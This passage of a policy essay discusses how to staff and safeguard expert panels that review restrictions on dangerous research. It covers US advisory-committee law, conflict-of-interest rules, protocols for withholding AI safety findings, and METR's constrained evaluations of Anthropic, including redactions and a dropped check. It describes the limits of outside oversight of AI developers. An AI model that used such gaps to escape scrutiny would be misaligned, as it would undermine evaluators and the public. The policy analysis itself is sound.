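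Because these interests conflict, a government can't correct for them by discounting every alarm or every reassurance. It also can't exclude everyone with a stake in the outcome. The best judge of whether a novice could follow a laboratory method is probably someone who used it last month, and a restriction might stop that person's research. The people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that built them. Including such people on a panel lets them vote on restrictions that could affect their own work, but without them the panel has to rely on what they tell it, which was Osterholm's complaint about the experts who briefed the bird flu board in 2012.

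### US rules for advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act usually applies when a federal agency sets up a committee of outsiders to advise it. The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), which the government reissued last December.

The agency first files a charter setting out the committee's mission and duties. Copies go to Congress and the Library of Congress, among others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*. The committee must announce its meetings and usually open them to the public, though officials can close a meeting to discuss secrets. The agency must also balance the members' points of view, but the act does not specify how to choose members. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a guide to membership that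 predates the latest rules, notes that an agency creating a committee on its own initiative had to submit a plan for achieving balance.

The act doesn't cover committees made up entirely of federal employees, such as the one that reviewed bomb manuals in 1997, or committees that the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence sets up. A government that wanted to avoid outside scrutiny could give the review to one of these committees.

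Federal conflict-of-interest law covers committee members appointed as special government employees, who work for the government part-time and give independent advice. It does not cover representatives, who speak for a group such as an industry or a union, because they are expected to take sides. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), a study by the office that audits agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives even though they wanted independent advice. Those agencies could therefore miss real conflicts.

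Suppose an agency appoints a virologist as a special government employee to a panel on DNA suppliers. The virologist works for a university and owns $200,000 of shares in one of the suppliers.

The virologist first files a financial disclosure report. Officials then check whether the panel's work could affect the value of the shares. If it could, the virologist must stay out of the matter. A Justice Department opinion on a defence committee explains that members cannot take part in particular matters in which they or their employers have a financial interest. To take part, the virologist could sell the shares or ask for a waiver.

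An official can grant a waiver if the interest is too small to affect the virologist's integrity. For advisory committees, the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* also allows a waiver if the official certifies in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Individual Waivers* sets out how to justify this, and one factor is how hard it would be to find someone equally qualified without a conflict. These rules allow for the fact that the best experts often have a stake, but the official who wants to appoint them makes the decision.

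The university job causes less difficulty, because another exemption lets members work on general policies that affect their employer in the same way as similar organisations. A very broad question, such as whether the biological literature has become more dangerous, may not count as a "particular matter", in which case the virologist could keep the shares and vote. This law does not cover the virologist's wish to keep publishing or loyalty to colleagues, because those interests are not financial.

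### How the National Academies choose a committee

Committees of the National Academies, the private institutions that produced the 2004 study of pathogen genomes, have been exempt from most of the advisory committee act since 1997, when Congress set separate conditions for them. One is that the government may not use advice from a committee that an agency manages or controls. The bird flu board, which reported through NIH, could not have met that condition.

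Staff at the Academies ask for nominations and choose a provisional committee. Candidates fill out a confidential form describing their jobs, investments, research funding and public positions on the subject. The Academies then post the members' names and short biographies and give the public 20 days to comment. At the first meeting, members discuss their own possible conflicts and biases in private. The committee hears outside evidence in public but deliberates in private. Other experts review the draft anonymously, and the Academies name them when the study is published.

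The Academies distinguish conflicts of interest from bias. A scientist who has argued for years that open publication is safe has a strong opinion, but has a conflict only if they could gain or lose from the result. The Academies may appoint a scientist who has only a strong opinion and balance it with someone else's. They try not to appoint anyone with a conflict, but can if they decide the conflict is unavoidable and disclose it publicly.

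Managing conflicts of interest depends on recognising them. Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab (2017) examined a National Academies committee on genetically engineered crops and found that six of its 20 members had financial conflicts that the Academies had not disclosed. The Academies replied that every member had complied with their policy and that Krimsky and Schwab had applied their own definition of a conflict. A ten-year review could avoid much of this argument by publishing each member's funding and investments and letting readers decide what counts as a conflict.

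The process also leaves the sponsor some influence, because the agency that pays for a study usually negotiates the question. A committee asked only whether a restriction would work may never examine its drawbacks.

### Members who serve in a personal capacity

International panels have to manage conflicts of interest involving governments as well as companies. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity rather than as representatives of a government or employer. Under the founding resolution, no more than two members can share a nationality or an affiliation, UN staff cannot serve, and members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them.

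About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, and a group of independent writers decide what to publish. Governments learn the findings early and can point out errors, but they can't remove conclusions they dislike.

Serving in a personal capacity protects members from official instructions but doesn't change who pays their salaries. A professor whose laboratory runs on computing power donated by a company still has the same reason to avoid offending that company. This matters less when a panel summarises published research, as both panels mostly do, because any reader can check the summary. Neither panel decides what anyone may publish. A panel that used secret evidence to recommend a restriction would need much more trust from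 the public.

### Excluding people with recent ties

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a model bill that would create a federal agency to license advanced AI systems. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, the agency's senior staff could not own AI-related shares or have worked at a leading AI company within the previous three years. After leaving the agency, they could not lobby for three years and could accept only "reasonable compensation" from employers. Mowshowitz worried about officials moving between the agency and the companies, but thought the rules might be too harsh.

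The rules would shrink the pool of candidates. Suppose 100 people can judge the safety of the newest models, and 60 of them have worked for a leading company in the past three years. Only 40 would remain, and the ban on shares would exclude more. Those who remain may also have outdated knowledge. A former employee who satisfied the rule in December 2026 would have left by December 2023, before developers introduced the models that reason at length.

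The model bill would partly make up for this by letting the agency hire faster than usual and offer up to 150% of the base salary for many posts. That might attract full-time officials, but it would be less help in recruiting members for a ten-year review, who might work 20 days a year and would be reluctant to give up three years of job opportunities.

The three-year employment rule is also a crude test of independence. It would exclude an engineer who resigned from a company in protest last year but allow a professor who has received the company's grants for a decade, though the professor may be more inclined to favour it. A better rule would cover research funding and donated equipment as well as jobs, and would limit the number of members with recent ties instead of excluding everyone who has them.

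### A protocol for withholding AI safety findings

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) puts more weight on how a committee makes and records its decisions. Navaie's protocol covers AI safety researchers who want to withhold part of a study because it could help someone do harm. A researcher could publish everything, remove dangerous details, share them only with vetted outsiders, or delay releasing them.

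A committee would decide each case. It would include at least the study's lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer with no link to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. The members would sign a form that answers five questions:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do
- whether removing details or controlling access would reduce the risk
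- which level of disclosure applies
- on what date, or after what event, someone must reconsider the decision

An incomplete form would be a reason to refuse the restriction. If the restriction were approved, a public log would record the type of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the members who signed.

Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members, or a failure to lift the restriction after the set date. A new committee would hear the challenge, and at least half of its members would have to be people who had not taken part in the original decision.

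This would clearly improve on the encryption case, where the companies have named no outside reviewers of the withheld weaknesses and set no date for reconsidering. But the lead researcher has a stake in the decision and may hold one of only three seats. A researcher might want to publish a dangerous result for the credit, or hide an embarrassing one by calling it dangerous. At a company, the internal safety team can take the outside expert's place when the knowledge is proprietary. If such a committee decided by majority vote, two insiders could outvote the independent reviewer. Navaie does require a named outside reviewer for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, and a standing body with recorded minutes for claims used to justify releasing a model.

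The lead researcher could explain the work to the committee and then leave before it decides. An appeal would be fairer if none of its judges had taken part in the original decision. Naming the committee's members makes them answerable for their reasons but also lets spies learn who has seen the material.

Outside checking seems to be rare in this field. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten AI safety papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or attempt to break its main result. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and Navaie coded them alone, but the true share is plausibly no higher than about 28%.

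### What METR could see and what it could publish

Choosing reviewers carefully achieves little if the organisation under review controls their evidence. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented recent example.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company won't publish some information because it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the company lets outside evaluators see it and report their conclusions. The company wants these evaluators to have expertise in advanced models and to own none of its shares. Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's.

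METR's November assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows the limits of this arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but not most of the key evidence behind them.

METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This is a serious limitation because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it, and outsiders cannot tell how likely that is.

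A company's right to redact a review is easy to overlook when the company doesn't use it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review, was published in October under terms that let Anthropic redact or veto the whole text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had more to remove when METR saw far more material in the autumn.

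Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. The plan had included a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Dropping a check can hide more than a redaction does, because it leaves the reviewers with no finding to describe.

Before this assessment appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

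METR took precautions against conflicts of interest in the autumn. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

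METR's record suggests these ties have not kept it from criticising Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) agreed that an earlier Anthropic model posed very little risk of automating research in a catastrophic way, but found the company's evidence for this inadequate. It noted that Anthropic had wrongly counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR published its original review alongside a version that responded to the company's planned corrections, so readers could see what had changed. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team also had not expected the autumn result, that AI was speeding up the research substantially.

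Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a criticism but can't require Anthropic to restore a dropped check or keep giving reviewers access next year. A government panel could have both powers if Congress granted them.

Even strong legal powers would not settle how to interpret the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that the science of losing control of AI is too young for conventional auditing. Accountants check a company's figures against agreed standards, but AI companies seldom make standardised, verifiable claims about risk, and there are no settled methods for testing them. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Research on information hazards has the same problem, so a panel should publish as much of its evidence as it safely can, even if people trust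 its members.

### A sample panel

Suppose Congress creates a panel of 12 voting members to carry out the ten-year reviews and the updates between them. The panel's first task is to decide whether AI has made a class of published laboratory methods dangerous enough to restrict.

Scientific societies, civil liberties groups and members of the public nominate candidates. The head of GAO appoints the members, because GAO neither funds biology nor collects intelligence. The same official already appoints the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payments. The proposed names go online for 20 days, as they do at the National Academies.

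Every candidate discloses jobs, investments, grants, donated equipment and public positions from the past five years, and the panel publishes a summary. At most four of the 12 members may have worked for or received money from an affected company or agency in the past three years, and no member may have such a tie now. Even if those four voted together, they would be three votes short of a majority.

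| Candidate | Possible bias | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Virologist who uses the methods and has a grant application pending | A restriction could end the research | Witness |
| Virologist who retired five years ago | Loyalty to former colleagues and their field | Member |
| Engineer who left an AI company 18 months ago and kept shares | A rule could change the value of the shares | Member after selling them, as one of the four |
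| Analyst at an institute whose donors want tighter controls | The donors may expect a particular result | Member if the analyst's own salary comes from elsewhere, otherwise witness |
| Serving intelligence officer | The agency may prefer secrecy | Witness |
| Statistician who designs medical trials | None obvious | Member and possible chair |

The panel handles the problem of expertise mainly by making the working virologist a witness. The virologist explains how hard the methods are, answers questions and leaves before the members deliberate. A second expert, who disagrees with the first, also testifies, and the retired virologist can tell when either is exaggerating. The panel also commissions a trial with novices so its decision doesn't rest entirely on testimony.

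Some conflicts emerge only during the work. If the trial uses a model made by the engineer's former employer, the other 11 members judge the result. The engineer leaves the room for that discussion and doesn't see the draft. The panel announces each recusal and the reason for it. It can waive a recusal only if it publishes an explanation, and the member concerned takes no part in that decision.

Congress provides several years of funding at once so that an agency can't punish an unwelcome finding by cutting the panel's budget. The panel pays members for their time, because unpaid work favours people whose employers have a reason to support it. It also pays the normal price to use AI models, because a company could withdraw free access.

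Access to secrets is the hardest part to arrange. The panel needs a legal right to see company records, and some of its members need security clearances. The agencies that grant clearances may have a stake in the result, so they must decide within a set time and give the panel's chair their reasons for any refusal. Some good candidates will still decline, because people who see the most sensitive intelligence usually agree to let the government check their later writing on related subjects, often for life. This is a heavy burden for a scientist who publishes in the same field. Members without a clearance can work on everything that isn't secret, but only members who have seen the secret evidence vote on questions that depend on it.

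A company can ask the panel to redact a fact, but the panel decides, and the company can appeal that decision to a judge. The panel can't overrule an agency that classifies something. It can appeal to an existing government body for classification disputes, though that body's members come largely from agencies that classify information. For every redaction, the report describes the kind of evidence removed and states whether the conclusion would change without it. Two panel members who did not write the draft check those statements against the full record.

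Members vote in writing before and after hearing the witnesses, and the panel publishes both totals. Dissenters write their own statements. Officials can remove dangerous facts from these statements, but not arguments. If the final vote is 7 to 5, the government should know that the evidence is disputed, and it may prefer a temporary restriction to a permanent one.

Members serve a single six-year term, so nobody has to please an official to be reappointed. The first 12 members serve staggered terms: four serve two years, four serve four years and four serve six years. After that, four new members join every two years. Everyone who voted in the first full review will have left by the second, in year ten, so no member will have to defend an earlier vote. Eight of the 12 will already have served for two or four years, long enough to know how the panel works and where its earlier estimates went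 wrong.
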